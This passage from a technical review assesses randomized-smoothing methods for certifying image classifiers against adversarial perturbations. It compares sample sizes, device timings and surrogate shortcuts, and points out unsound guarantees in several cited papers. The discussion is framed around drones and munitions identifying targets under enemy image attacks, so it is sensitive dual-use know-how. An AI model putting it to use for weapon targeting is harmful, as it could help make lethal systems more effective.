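However, much of that time adds very little to the radius that can be certified. If the Jetson stopped after 15 seconds, it would have completed about 45,000 passes, and the largest possible radius would be 3.61σ, against 3.81σ for the full sample. At the same speed, 2,000 passes would take 0.7 seconds with SqueezeNet and 1.8 seconds with ResNet-110. On the Pi they would take 4.8 seconds with ShuffleNet and 13.8 seconds with SqueezeNet, which just fits into the approach. *RRISE* (2026) calls the computation needed for sampling "prohibitive" where latency matters, and Kumari and colleagues see it as an obstacle for self-driving cars and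 live video. Both judgements hold for 100,000 samples per frame but are too sweeping for an occasional certificate from 2,000 samples. Adaptive sampling, which takes fewer samples on easy images, can lower the average further.

The small-device timings are for CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, and larger images would take longer. An image of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many pixels, but the time doesn't grow by the full factor because networks for large images shrink them in their early layers. On the desktop card used by Cohen and colleagues, an ImageNet certificate took about seven times as long as a CIFAR-10 one. If the same ratio held on the Jetson, the 91.8 seconds for ResNet-110 would become 11 minutes, and only five passes would fit into a frame.

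A designer could instead shrink the camera image before classifying it. This is plausible because a vehicle several hundred metres away may fill only a few dozen pixels anyway. Cohen and colleagues proved that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels and classifying the smaller image doubles the certified ℓ2 radius in the original image. But the larger radius doesn't always mean better protection. A change of one grey level in every pixel also has twice the ℓ2 size in an image with four times the pixels, so the protection per pixel stays the same. The larger radius is a real improvement against an attacker who can alter only a fixed number of pixels.

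Different software or batching could make these times shorter or longer. The tests ran in PyTorch, a general research framework, and on the Pi they used only the main processor. Product engineers normally convert a network to faster software for the specific chip, so a fielded version might well be faster. The paper doesn't give the batch size or power setting, but it argues that such devices have too little memory and parallelism to batch effectively. That would partly explain why the A100 server card certified a CIFAR-10 image in 9.8 seconds, about nine times as fast as the Jetson with the same type of network.

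The times are also averages from a device running only the test. The SqueezeNet vote takes exactly one frame interval on an otherwise idle Jetson, so it would miss its deadline every time once navigation and tracking were also using the processor.

### When each pass becomes more expensive

So far, the computation has grown only with n. Several ways of improving smoothing also enlarge the base network, which increases the computation for every noisy copy.

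Denoised smoothing is the most important of these for anyone who already has a trained classifier. A second network first removes the noise from each copy, and the ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. The guarantee still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser and classifier can be treated as a single base network. Kumari and colleagues describe the approach as a way to protect existing classifiers, including ones whose internal workings are hidden from the user. The developer doesn't have to train the classifier on noisy images, a step without which smoothing collapsed in the comparison above.

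The time for one image becomes

n × (time of the denoiser + time of the classifier).

A light denoiser adds little computation. Newer versions use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, because such models are trained to remove exactly this kind of noise. They can clean a copy in a single step, but that step may take far more computation than the classifier. If a denoiser took nine times as much computation as SqueezeNet, for example, the Jetson would manage ten passes per frame instead of 100, one short of the minimum for PREDICT. The extra computation can be worthwhile on a server, since a large denoiser raises the share of copies that the classifier gets right, but smoothing looked possible on a drone because the classifier needed so little computation.

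Kumari and colleagues report that using an ensemble of networks as the base classifier makes the votes more consistent under noise and improves the certificates. But this also adds computation, because every network has to run on every noisy copy of the input. An ensemble of five needs five times the computation of a single network unless another method reduces it.

### Voting over synthesized radar views

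With radar, changes in viewing angle can replace random noise, since the same vehicle looks very different from different angles. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative network to redraw a radar image as it might look from other directions. A classifier labels each synthetic view, and the majority label becomes the prediction. The team tested votes over one, five and ten views on 500 MSTAR images of ten vehicle types.

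Under the strongest PGD attack in the study, the undefended classifier got every image wrong, while accuracy was 82% with one synthetic view and 94% with a vote over ten. Another attack adds a few physically plausible bright reflections to the target. With three reflections added, using ten views raised accuracy from 31% to 86%. On unattacked images, accuracy was 95% with ten views and 90% for the undefended classifier.

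Randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies did far worse in the same tests, but the comparison is weak evidence about certificates. At the lightest noise level, σ = 0.002, a vote of 100 can certify a radius of at most 0.003. Even the weakest attack, which shifts each of 16,384 pixels by 0.001, has an ℓ2 size of about 0.13, roughly 40 times that radius. On unattacked images, smoothing with the lightest noise was 99% accurate, better than ten synthetic views, but heavier noise reduced accuracy to 29% and then 20%. One would expect such a drop from a classifier that wasn't trained on noisy images, though the paper describes this one only as pretrained.

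The method uses ten votes rather than thousands, but each vote requires a new image. The generator is a diffusion model that builds each image through repeated denoising, so a single vote involves many network runs. Brignac and colleagues give the total computation as N × (generation + classification) and report no times. Ten votes could easily take longer than several hundred passes of a small classifier.

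Semantic smoothing also certifies nothing, because the attacked image goes directly into the generator and no theorem limits how much a small change there could alter all the views at once. With Gaussian noise, shifting the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount, and the proof depends on knowing how much the two distributions overlap. Adding Gaussian noise before the generator would make the smoothing theorem apply again, since the theorem allows the base function to be random. But the device would then have to run the generator separately on each of at least ten noisy copies, or 100 to certify a radius of 1.5σ.

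The defence has no certificate, so the evidence for it comes from the attacks the team tried, all of which targeted the classifier alone. The team did not test an attacker who knows about the generator and optimises against the whole system, leaving that to future work. Attacks of this kind have broken many earlier defences.

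## Using fewer samples and keeping the guarantee

Semantic smoothing needs only ten votes but provides no certificate. Other methods keep the certificate by still computing a lower bound on p, the winning class's true share of the vote, and save time by leaving out votes that would hardly change the result. Checking whether an image's radius reaches a required value often takes far fewer votes than measuring the radius precisely, so the saving depends on which the user needs.

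### A smaller fixed sample

The simplest method is to run CERTIFY with a smaller n. The device stops after n votes on every image, and the certificate is as reliable as before because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid at any sample size, but the radius shrinks. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) calculated how much it shrinks in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*.

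The lower bound falls short of the true p by about z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 3.09 at α = 0.001. When most copies agree, p(1 − p) is small, so even a modest sample puts the bound close to p. If p is at least 0.8 on every image, the average radius over a data set is roughly

(1 − 1.64 z/√n) × the average radius with unlimited samples.

By this formula, 100,000 samples keep 98% of the average radius, 10,000 keep 95%, 1,000 keep 84% and 100 keep 49%. Going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 therefore shrinks the average radius by about 15%, but going from 1,000 to 100 shrinks it far more.

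The team tested this on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had published. On CIFAR-10, cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered the average radius by 13 to 19%, depending on the noise level, and cutting them to 100 lowered it by 45 to 49%. On ImageNet, the same cuts lowered it by 18 to 30% and 51 to 56%. The paper's headline loss of about 20% therefore fits 1,000 samples on small images, but not 100 samples. *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Seferis, Burton and Kollias, had already suggested that accepting losses of this size might make real-time certification possible.

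An average radius can mislead, however. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that easy images influence the average heavily. A drone designer who needs a certain radius has to know how many images still reach it. Seferis and colleagues derived a limit of z/√n on the loss of certified accuracy, assuming that p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The limit is 3 percentage points at 10,000 samples, 10 at 1,000 and 31 at 100, and the average losses they measured were smaller.

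*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that take an image and text and produce text or robot commands. A fixed list of commands, such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", can serve as the classes. But each vote requires a complete answer from a large model, so 100 votes would take far longer than 100 passes of a small classifier.

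### A different sample size for each image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, chose the sample size separately for each image. The user supplies a full sample size, such as 100,000, and the largest acceptable loss of radius, such as 0.05. A program then works out, for each possible p, the smallest sample that keeps the loss within that limit. Computing this lookup table took less than a second, and it doesn't depend on the network. For each image, the procedure is as follows:

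1. Run 1,000 noisy copies and compute a rough interval for p.
2. Look up the sample sizes for values in that interval and take the largest.
3. Run the remaining copies and compute the radius from all the votes.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, with a permitted loss of 0.05, the average sample size fell from 100,000 to about 33,000, and the time for 500 images from 962 minutes to 317. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the average sample size was about 22,000.

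*RRISE* describes input-specific budgeting as using fewer votes on easy inputs and more on ambiguous ones. With a fixed limit on the loss, this method does the reverse and gives the clearest images the most votes, because extra votes enlarge their radii the most. That is a poor use of time on a drone that only needs to know whether an image can be certified at a required radius. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the method certified 49.4% of images correctly at a radius of 0.5, compared with 52.0% when every image got the method's average number of votes.

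The published algorithm's final count includes the 1,000 votes that determined the sample size, but the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A designer who wants the stated α to hold strictly should discard those votes and draw new ones, which takes up to 1,000 extra passes.

### Testing against a required radius

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, fixed the required radius r in advance and tested for it in stages. After a pilot sample has picked the class, the first stage uses 100 new noisy copies, and later stages use 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. Each stage has three possible outcomes:

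- If the lower bound on p is high enough for radius r, the procedure returns the class and stops.
- If an upper bound on p shows that the image almost certainly can't reach r, it abstains and stops.
- Otherwise it goes on to the next stage, and it abstains if the last stage is also inconclusive.

A false certificate can arise by chance at any of the four stages, so each stage may use only a quarter of α. To make up for this, the last stage uses more than the usual 100,000 samples.

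On CIFAR-10, with σ and r both 0.25, 75% of images finished in the first stage and 16% in the second. On average, an image needed about a twentieth of 100,000 samples, or about a thirty-fourth with a training method that makes the network more consistent under noise. The reduction was smaller at larger radii, because even a unanimous vote of 100 samples can't certify them. At r = 0.75, it was only five- to sixfold.

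The team added a shortcut called K-consensus to the staged test to reduce the computation that ensembles need. The networks run in order of their accuracy on noisy images. If the first K agree, the procedure averages their scores and skips the rest. The smoothing theorem still applies because it treats the ensemble and its shortcut together as one base network. For ten networks with K = 5, K-consensus alone made certification 1.6 times as fast with no loss of average radius. With K = 2, it was 3.25 times as fast and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain over a single network.

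K-consensus and staged testing together made the ten-network ensemble 67 times as fast at r = 0.25, cutting the computation per image from a million network runs to the equivalent of about 15,000. The single network with consistency training is still the better choice for a small processor. It needed about 3,000 runs and certified 66.0% of images correctly, against 70.4% for the ensemble.

An ensemble can raise p itself, whereas extra samples only bring the estimate closer to the true p. In one of the team's worked examples, an ensemble of 50 increased the expected radius by 191%, while taking 50 times as many samples from a single network increased it by 28%.

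### Stopping after any vote

Fixed-size stages waste votes when the votes settle the answer soon after a stage begins. But a device can't recompute the ordinary bound after every vote and stop at the first favourable result, because each check adds another chance of error and the total risk would exceed α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solved this with confidence sequences, which give an interval for p after every vote. The probability that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most α, so the device can stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

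One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were p₀. If p₀ is correct, the gambler has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 units, so the device can rule out p₀ at α = 0.001 once that happens. To certify a required radius r, it has to rule out every share up to and including Φ(r/σ). Voráček shows how to compute in advance the number of votes the winning class needs at each point, so to run the test, a drone would only have to compare a count with a stored table.

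Voráček compared this method with staged testing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0:

| Required radius | Samples, staged testing | Samples, betting | Time, staged testing | Time, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 0.13 s | 0.05 s |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 0.23 s | 0.17 s |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 0.30 s | 0.17 s |

These averages depend heavily on the network. When Voráček retrained the model and repeated the experiment, betting took 2,206 samples at a radius of 0.5, which was four times as many as before but still fewer than staged testing needed. Deciding whether one radius can be certified takes far fewer samples than measuring p precisely. Narrowing the interval for p to a width of 0.02 took about 47,000 samples.

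### More from the same votes

A device can also get a larger radius without running the network more often. Counting the votes for the runner-up separately, instead of assuming that it gets all the remaining votes, gives a radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where q is the runner-up's share. The device must then divide α between bounds on p and q. In Voráček's CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1.0, this raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.61. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) refines the intervals for several classes further, and also uses limits on how quickly the network's output can change to obtain tighter certificates.

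Voráček also improved the Clopper-Pearson bound. The ordinary bound is slightly looser than necessary because vote counts are whole numbers. Adding one random number to the calculation corrects this and provably gives the best possible interval. The gain is modest. Certifying a radius of 1σ takes 40 unanimous votes with the ordinary bound and about 34 on average with the randomized one.

Generating the noise takes time too. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) points out that a tester can generate one set of noise patterns and reuse it for every image. Each certificate remains valid, but an unlucky set can cause errors on many images at once. Reuse is riskier on a weapon, because an enemy who extracted the patterns from a captured drone could design an image to fool them, and α would no longer limit the chance of a false certificate.

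### An easy image and a borderline one

Suppose a drone must certify a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25, with α = 0.001. The radius equals σ, so it has to show that p is above 84.1%.

On an easy image, 99% of noisy copies get the same label. The first stage of the staged test requires 96 matching votes out of 100, which this image gets more than 99% of the time. Including the pilot sample, the test then takes 200 passes. On a Jetson Orin Nano, at the speeds given earlier for CIFAR-10 images, that takes 0.07 seconds with SqueezeNet and 0.18 seconds with ResNet-110. The betting method can stop at the 55th vote if no copy has disagreed, or at about the 76th if one has. The staged test is just as quick to abstain on a hopeless image, such as one where only 60 of the first 100 copies agree.

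An image with p = 84.5% has a true radius of 0.254, just large enough to qualify for a certificate. Samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are almost never enough to decide the result, so the test goes on to its last stage. By the end, it has used 131,200 passes, which take 44 seconds with SqueezeNet and two minutes with ResNet-110, and the chance of a certificate is still only about one half. At 120 kilometres per hour, the drone would fly 1.5 kilometres in 44 seconds.

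Few images are this close to the limit. Those that reach the last stage mostly have a true radius between about 0.24 and 0.26. In the experiment with the twentyfold saving, they made up 3% of the test set but accounted for about 80% of all the passes.

### Average time and reserved time

A test laboratory gets the full benefit of a lower average. A twentyfold saving would cut the 42 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set to about two. But a drone has to reserve time for the slowest image, which takes 131,200 passes with staged testing instead of 100,100. Consecutive video frames show the same object from nearly the same position, so slow images are likely to come in runs, and the drone can't count on a fast image to make up for a slow one.

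An attacker may need only a small change to make an image slow to test. By the worst-case formula given earlier, a change of size 0.25 at σ = 0.25 can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by up to 1. This could move an image with p = 97.7% and a radius of 0.50 to the 84.1% boundary, where the test takes longest. The attacker wouldn't have to change the answer or exceed the radius that the drone is trying to certify. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured attack, and a real attacker might achieve less. Images with a radius well above 0.50 would stay clear of the boundary.

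Graphics processors reduce the saving further because they run many noisy copies at once. If one runs 100 copies together, it saves no time when the 55th vote would have been enough. In Voráček's comparison at a radius of 0.5, staged testing used 3.7 times as many samples as betting but took only 2.6 times as long. Even that speedup relied on batches that mixed copies of different images, so that copies of undecided images could replace those of decided ones. A drone examining a single object has no other images to fill the batch.

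If the designer caps n and has the device abstain at the cap, an attacker can force abstentions but not delays. The cap reduces coverage, since some images that should be certified won't be. The table shows this loss for a required radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25, using a single fixed sample and leaving out the pilot.

| Cap on n | Share of votes needed | True radius needed for an even chance of a certificate | Jetson, SqueezeNet | Jetson, ResNet-110 |
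|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.03 s | 0.09 s |
| 1,000 | 87.7% | 0.29 | 0.33 s | 0.92 s |
| 10,000 | 85.3% | 0.26 | 3.3 s | 9.2 s |
| 100,000 | 84.5% | 0.25 | 33 s | 92 s |

A cap of 1,000 samples looks like the best compromise for a drone that needs only one or a few identifications during its approach. The cap mainly prevents certification of images with a true radius between 0.25 and about 0.3. An experiment by Horváth and colleagues suggests how many images that might be. 91.4% of their images finished within the first two stages, so stopping there would have left at most 8.6% without a certificate they could otherwise have received. Some of those would have failed certification anyway.

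Once the schedule reserves time for 1,000 passes, stopping early does not shorten the time the designer must plan for. A fixed sample of 1,000 is simpler and slightly more likely to certify a borderline image, because it uses all of α in one test. Early stopping still reduces heat and frees the processor for navigation.

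## Replacing sampling with a cheap estimate

Even with early stopping, the ordinary bound needs at least ten votes to certify anything at α = 0.001, and most images need about a hundred or more. Four methods published since 2024 are meant to use fewer by estimating the result instead of counting votes. The estimate comes from a function called a surrogate, which usually takes one forward pass.

When the device samples, it draws the noise itself, so the Clopper-Pearson bound holds for any network and any image, including one that an enemy has altered. A surrogate's estimate of p has no such general guarantee. If the estimate is too high, the radius is too large and the certificate may be false, so each surrogate method needs its own argument that the estimate does not exceed p.

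The argument also determines the kind of guarantee. Randomized smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, meaning that the chance of a false certificate is at most α for every image. A marginal guarantee limits only the average error rate over many images, so it can hold even if certain kinds of image fail every time.

### Predicting the vote count

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained a second network to predict how a vote of 100,000 would turn out. They ran the base network on noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 images, recorded each class's share of the votes, and trained the surrogate to produce those shares from the clean image. Sampling took 180 to 190 hours and training at most 70 minutes. To certify a new image, the method works as follows:

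1. Run PREDICT on 100 noisy copies to get a label.
2. Run the surrogate once and multiply its predicted shares by 100,000, which gives imaginary vote counts.
3. Abstain if the surrogate's leading class differs from the label.
4. Otherwise put the imaginary count into the Clopper-Pearson formula and convert the result into a radius.

The last step is unsound because the formula accounts for sampling error in 100,000 real votes but not for the surrogate's error. If 84% of noisy copies get the winning label and the surrogate predicts 99%, the method reports a radius of 2.29σ when the true radius is 0.99σ. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate can overestimate the radius.

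In their experiments, the average radius was 5 to 10% smaller than with sampling. Individual images can still receive radii that are far too large, so the smaller average doesn't guarantee a safety margin. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares Accelerated Smoothing with plain sampling on CIFAR-10, using noise-trained networks and σ = 0.5. At a radius of 1.0, Accelerated Smoothing correctly classified and certified 30.4% of images, compared with 21.8% for plain sampling. If both used the same base network, at least 8.6% of the images received a radius that 100,000 real votes did not support.

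Accelerated Smoothing therefore guarantees only the label. Because the label comes from 100 real votes, it matches the smoothed classifier's answer on any image except with probability α. The radius is not guaranteed for any function. The method uses 101 passes, so it takes about as long as PREDICT alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that it is nearly 600 times as fast as sampling 100,000 copies, but in the later comparison it was about 25 times as fast.

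### Modelling the noise mathematically

Laplace-bridged smoothing, introduced in April 2026, doesn't need a trained surrogate. It calculates approximately how noise would affect the network's scores, in four steps:

1. Run the network once and compute its slopes, which describe how the features in its second-to-last layer respond to small changes in each pixel.
2. Assume that the features keep changing at that rate however large the noise is. The class scores then follow a bell curve whose mean μ is the scores on the clean image. The slopes determine most of its variance Σ, and a further term allows for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
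3. Replace the bell curve with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. With K classes, its parameter for class k is (1/Σₖₖ)(1 − 2/K + (e^μₖ/K²) Σₗ e^−μₗ), where the last sum runs over all classes.
4. Draw 100,000 sets of shares from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the largest share, and treat the count as votes in the usual formula.

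Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution over ten classes takes far less computation than running a network. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 thumbnails, the method took 0.9 to 2.8 seconds per image on small devices, 28 to 494 times as fast as plain sampling with 100,000 copies. The last two columns of the table show what sampling could have achieved in the same time, assuming its speed stayed the same and every vote agreed.

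| Device | Network | Time per image | Speed-up | Real votes in the same time | Largest radius from those votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | 2.8 s | 33 | 3,050 | 2.84σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 1.2 s | 28 | 3,600 | 2.89σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 1.4 s | 494 | 203 | 1.83σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 0.9 s | 267 | 375 | 2.09σ |

All four times are too long for a video frame but short enough for a single identification during an approach. The speed-ups shrink when the comparison is with a smaller sample. On the Jetson, a capped vote of 1,000 is about three times as fast as the Laplace-bridged method with either network. On the Pi, which runs networks much more slowly, the Laplace-bridged method is faster than the capped vote.

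The paper states that the method "preserves formal robustness guarantees" without noise training. Its own CIFAR-10 results, at σ = 0.5, contradict this:

| Method, network trained without noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 100,000 votes | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

A bound from 100,000 votes almost never falls more than one percentage point below the true p, so the sampling row is close to the best a valid certificate based on p could achieve. To certify a radius of 0.5 at this noise level, p must be above 84.1%. Laplace-bridged smoothing put the correct class's p above that level on 81.1% of images, but real votes confirmed it on 0.8% of images. The supposed lower bound was therefore above the true value on about 80% of the test set. A valid bound with the stated failure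 probability would be too high on about one image in a thousand.

The paper does not draw this inference from the table. It depends on both rows using the same network. The paper describes a single type of CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-110 trained without noise, but doesn't specify whether the two rows share weights. Different weights could hardly explain the gap, because networks trained this way generally fail on noisy images. The ImageNet results follow the same pattern, with 0.4% for sampling and 67.0% for the new method at radius 0.

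Noise training should raise p and enlarge the certificates, as it did for plain sampling, but with Laplace-bridged smoothing it slightly lowered certified accuracy. According to the paper, this happened because noise training moves the scores out of the range where the approximation is most accurate.

The error most likely comes from the second step, which assumes constant slopes. That is reasonable for tiny changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a thumbnail has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, roughly half the distance of 55 between an all-black thumbnail and an all-white one. The slopes at the clean image are of very little use for predicting how the network behaves that far away. The paper proves a limit on the third step's error that applies only when the scores vary little, and it proves no limit on the error from assuming constant slopes. Drawing more Dirichlet samples doesn't reduce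 that error, because it only measures the Dirichlet distribution more precisely.

With the stated probability, the confidence bound covers only how often the predicted class wins in draws from that Dirichlet distribution, not how the smoothed classifier or the base network behaves on any image. The experiments measured only certified accuracy and time, so they could not reveal a false certificate. A developer can check for one by running the network on 100 noisy copies of a certified image. If it assigns most of them to classes other than the certified one, the certificate can't be relied on.

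### Correcting the surrogate's errors

Conformal calibration corrects a surrogate without requiring the developer to know why it makes errors. A developer might set aside 99 images not used in training. For each image, the developer runs enough noisy copies to get a reliable lower bound on the winning share, subtracts that bound from the surrogate's prediction, and sorts the 99 differences by size.

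The difference for a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. If the device subtracts that 95th difference from every prediction, the results will be valid lower bounds 95% of the time on average. This works with any surrogate, because a bad one gets a larger correction. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the calibration images are interchangeable draws from the same source.

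*RRISE* uses this correction. Its surrogate starts as a copy of the base network, and only the last layer is retrained, to predict vote shares from 10,000 noisy copies per image. Write q for the surrogate's top share and δ for the correction, which the paper calls the offset. The guarantee is

P(p ≥ q − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ,

where β is the chance that sampling errors spoil a bound and γ is the share of images that the ranking leaves uncovered. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). If q − δ is above one half and the bound holds, the surrogate's label is also the smoothed classifier's label. The device gets both the label and the radius from one pass.

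In the main comparison on four image data sets, certified accuracy at radius 0 was at most 0.84 percentage points lower than with 10,000 samples. But the allowed failure rate was 25%, compared with 0.1% in most smoothing experiments. Lower failure rates require larger offsets. Since q cannot exceed 1, the offset also limits the radius, as the following table shows.

| Permitted failure rate | CIFAR-10 offset | CIFAR-10 largest radius | CIFAR-100 offset | CIFAR-100 largest radius |
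|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 2.05σ | 0.16 | 0.99σ |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.08σ | 0.44 | 0.15σ |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.77σ | 0.57 | none |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.25σ | 0.76 | none |

At a 5% failure rate on CIFAR-100, a set of thumbnail images in 100 classes, q − δ is at most 0.43, so no image can reach one half and certified accuracy should be zero. But the paper lists 33.91%, the same as at every other failure rate. The most likely explanation, again inferred from the published tables, is that the calculation of certified accuracy left out the offset, although the paper's definition includes it. If so, the 0.84-point gap is between sampling and an uncorrected surrogate, and the true loss of accuracy is unknown.

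Preparing the surrogate takes 500 million to a billion passes, mostly to label the training images. By the paper's calculation, the surrogate saves that many passes after 50,000 to 100,000 queries, compared with taking 10,000 samples for each query. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 queries take 56 minutes. Compared with methods that stop sampling early, the surrogate needs 165,000 to 425,000 queries to save as many passes.

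In these figures, a pass in the laboratory counts the same as a pass on the drone. This makes the method look worse than it is for military use, because a server pass before delivery uses none of the munition's time or battery power. A munition with a 15-second approach processes only 450 frames in its life, so it would take about 220 munitions to break even at 100,000 frames, but they could all carry the same surrogate.

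### A surrogate under attack

The larger problem for a weapon is that calibration uses unattacked images. An enemy alters an image deliberately, so the altered image is not a random draw from the same source as the calibration images, and the ranking argument doesn't apply to it.

If an attacker changes a clean image x into x′ within the radius that RRISE would certify for x, and that certificate is valid, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer on both images. But the device receives only x′, and it runs the surrogate, an ordinary network that takes no vote, instead of the smoothed classifier. An attacker who can search the surrogate for weak points may find an x′ to which it gives the wrong label and a top share near 1. The offset would then be too small, and the device would report a positive radius around a wrong answer.

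The limitations section of *RRISE* warns that calibration may fail when the mix of inputs changes, and suggests monitoring or recalibration. It doesn't discuss inputs that an attacker has already perturbed. The guarantee therefore covers the smoothed classifier only on unattacked images from the calibration source, and at the main setting it holds on average for at least 75% of them. That could help in surveying a large collection of clean images, but it isn't a runtime certificate against an enemy.

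Adding a real vote over 100 samples, as Accelerated Smoothing does, would protect the label, but the radius would still come from a surrogate that the enemy can manipulate.

### Allowing for the attack during calibration

Zargarbashi and colleagues designed their method, ProxC, to remain valid on attacked images. The user fixes a radius r in advance, so ProxC doesn't estimate one. A test called the proxy, which takes little compute, then approves or rejects each image. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an image whose answer the attacker has changed. ProxC limits false approvals to a chosen share of all inputs, 5% in the experiments.

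Before delivery, the developer collects a few hundred clean images like those the system will encounter. They need no labels, but must not come from the training set. The developer then follows three steps:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate, with 2,000 passes, on each image and note which ones it cannot certify at radius r. Only these can become false approvals.
2. Add noise to each image once, run the network, and record its score for the predicted class.
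3. Set the lowest threshold at which few enough of the uncertified images score above it.

The device runs the network on 50 noisy copies of the image and takes a vote to choose the label. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy, and the proxy accepts the image if the score for that label is above the threshold. This takes 51 passes.

The guarantee survives an attack because the proxy scores a noisy copy. By the same overlap argument that underlies smoothing, a change of size r can raise the chance of approval from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). The developer can therefore work backwards from the 5% limit and calibrate to the stricter level

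Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the proxy may falsely approve at most 2.7% of inputs during calibration, because an attacker could raise that rate to 5%. The table applies the formula to the team's ImageNet experiments with ResNet-50.

| Radius | Level allowed in calibration | Measured false approvals | Approved by the proxy | Certified with 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 72.9% | 78.8% |
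| 0.14 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 46.3% | 64.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 29.0% | 54.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | – | none | 45.5% |

These percentages include images that the model mislabeled. Counting only correct answers at a radius of 0.14, ProxC certified 48.5% of images and full smoothing 56.1%. The proxy quickly falls further behind full smoothing as the radius grows, and at 0.75 it approves nothing. By the calibration formula, the proxy would need about 1,200 images to approve anything at a limit of 0.08%, and the team used 200 to 500.

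A version called ProxC-H does more computation before delivery, using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, but adds none at runtime. With a larger network, a vision transformer that receives denoised images, ProxC-H approved 38.9% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate. Calibrating on 500 images takes 10 million passes, which would take about three hours at the ImageNet speed of Cohen and colleagues' desktop card, though a transformer with a denoiser would be slower.

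### What a 5% limit permits

ProxC guarantees that, on average, an attacker can flip the label the device returns and still get the proxy's approval on at most 5% of future inputs. This holds even if the attacker knows the network completely and can change any image by up to r, but it requires that the attacker not know the noise in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked the system with a version of PGD designed to defeat smoothing, and false approvals stayed below the limit.

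The limit applies to all inputs, not just approved ones. If the proxy approves 56 of every 100 images, up to 5 of those 56, or about one in eleven, could have flipped labels. The rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may do worse, and every drone that carries it would have the same higher error rate. For the vision transformer at radius 0, the team measured 5.8%.

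The limit applies to the average across all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can exceed it in rare classes. If field ambulances make up 4% of the inputs, the proxy could pass every ambulance as robust when an attacker could flip all their labels, and the average could still be below 5%. A military buyer would probably care more about such a class than about the average.

The proof also does not quite apply to the device, because it relies on the smoothed classifier's exact answer, which the device only estimates from 50 votes. If an attack brings the vote close to a tie, the estimate can be wrong even on an image that the full certificate covers.

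A fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, it needed 829 passes on average and certified 72.4% of images, slightly more than full smoothing because the proxy wrongly approves some images. The guarantee is still only marginal, since the full certificate is never run on images the proxy approves. A designer would also have to reserve time for about 2,000 passes, because any image might be rejected.

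The 51-pass version suits a small processor much better. On the Jetson Orin Nano, at the speeds measured for thumbnails, 51 passes take 17 milliseconds with SqueezeNet and 47 with ResNet-110. The SqueezeNet time fits within a video frame and leaves time for other software. At the speed of the road-sign pipeline, 51 passes would take half a second.

The fastest version, ProxC-A, needs only one pass. A single noisy copy provides both the label and the score, and calibration doesn't need the full certificate either. The guarantee limits how often the proxy approves a noisy label that differs from the network's answer on the clean, unattacked image. ProxC-A is the only one of these methods that offers a guarantee under attack and takes no longer than ordinary classification. However, because the label comes from a single noisy copy, it may change from one run to the next even without an attack.

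### When the battlefield differs from the calibration set

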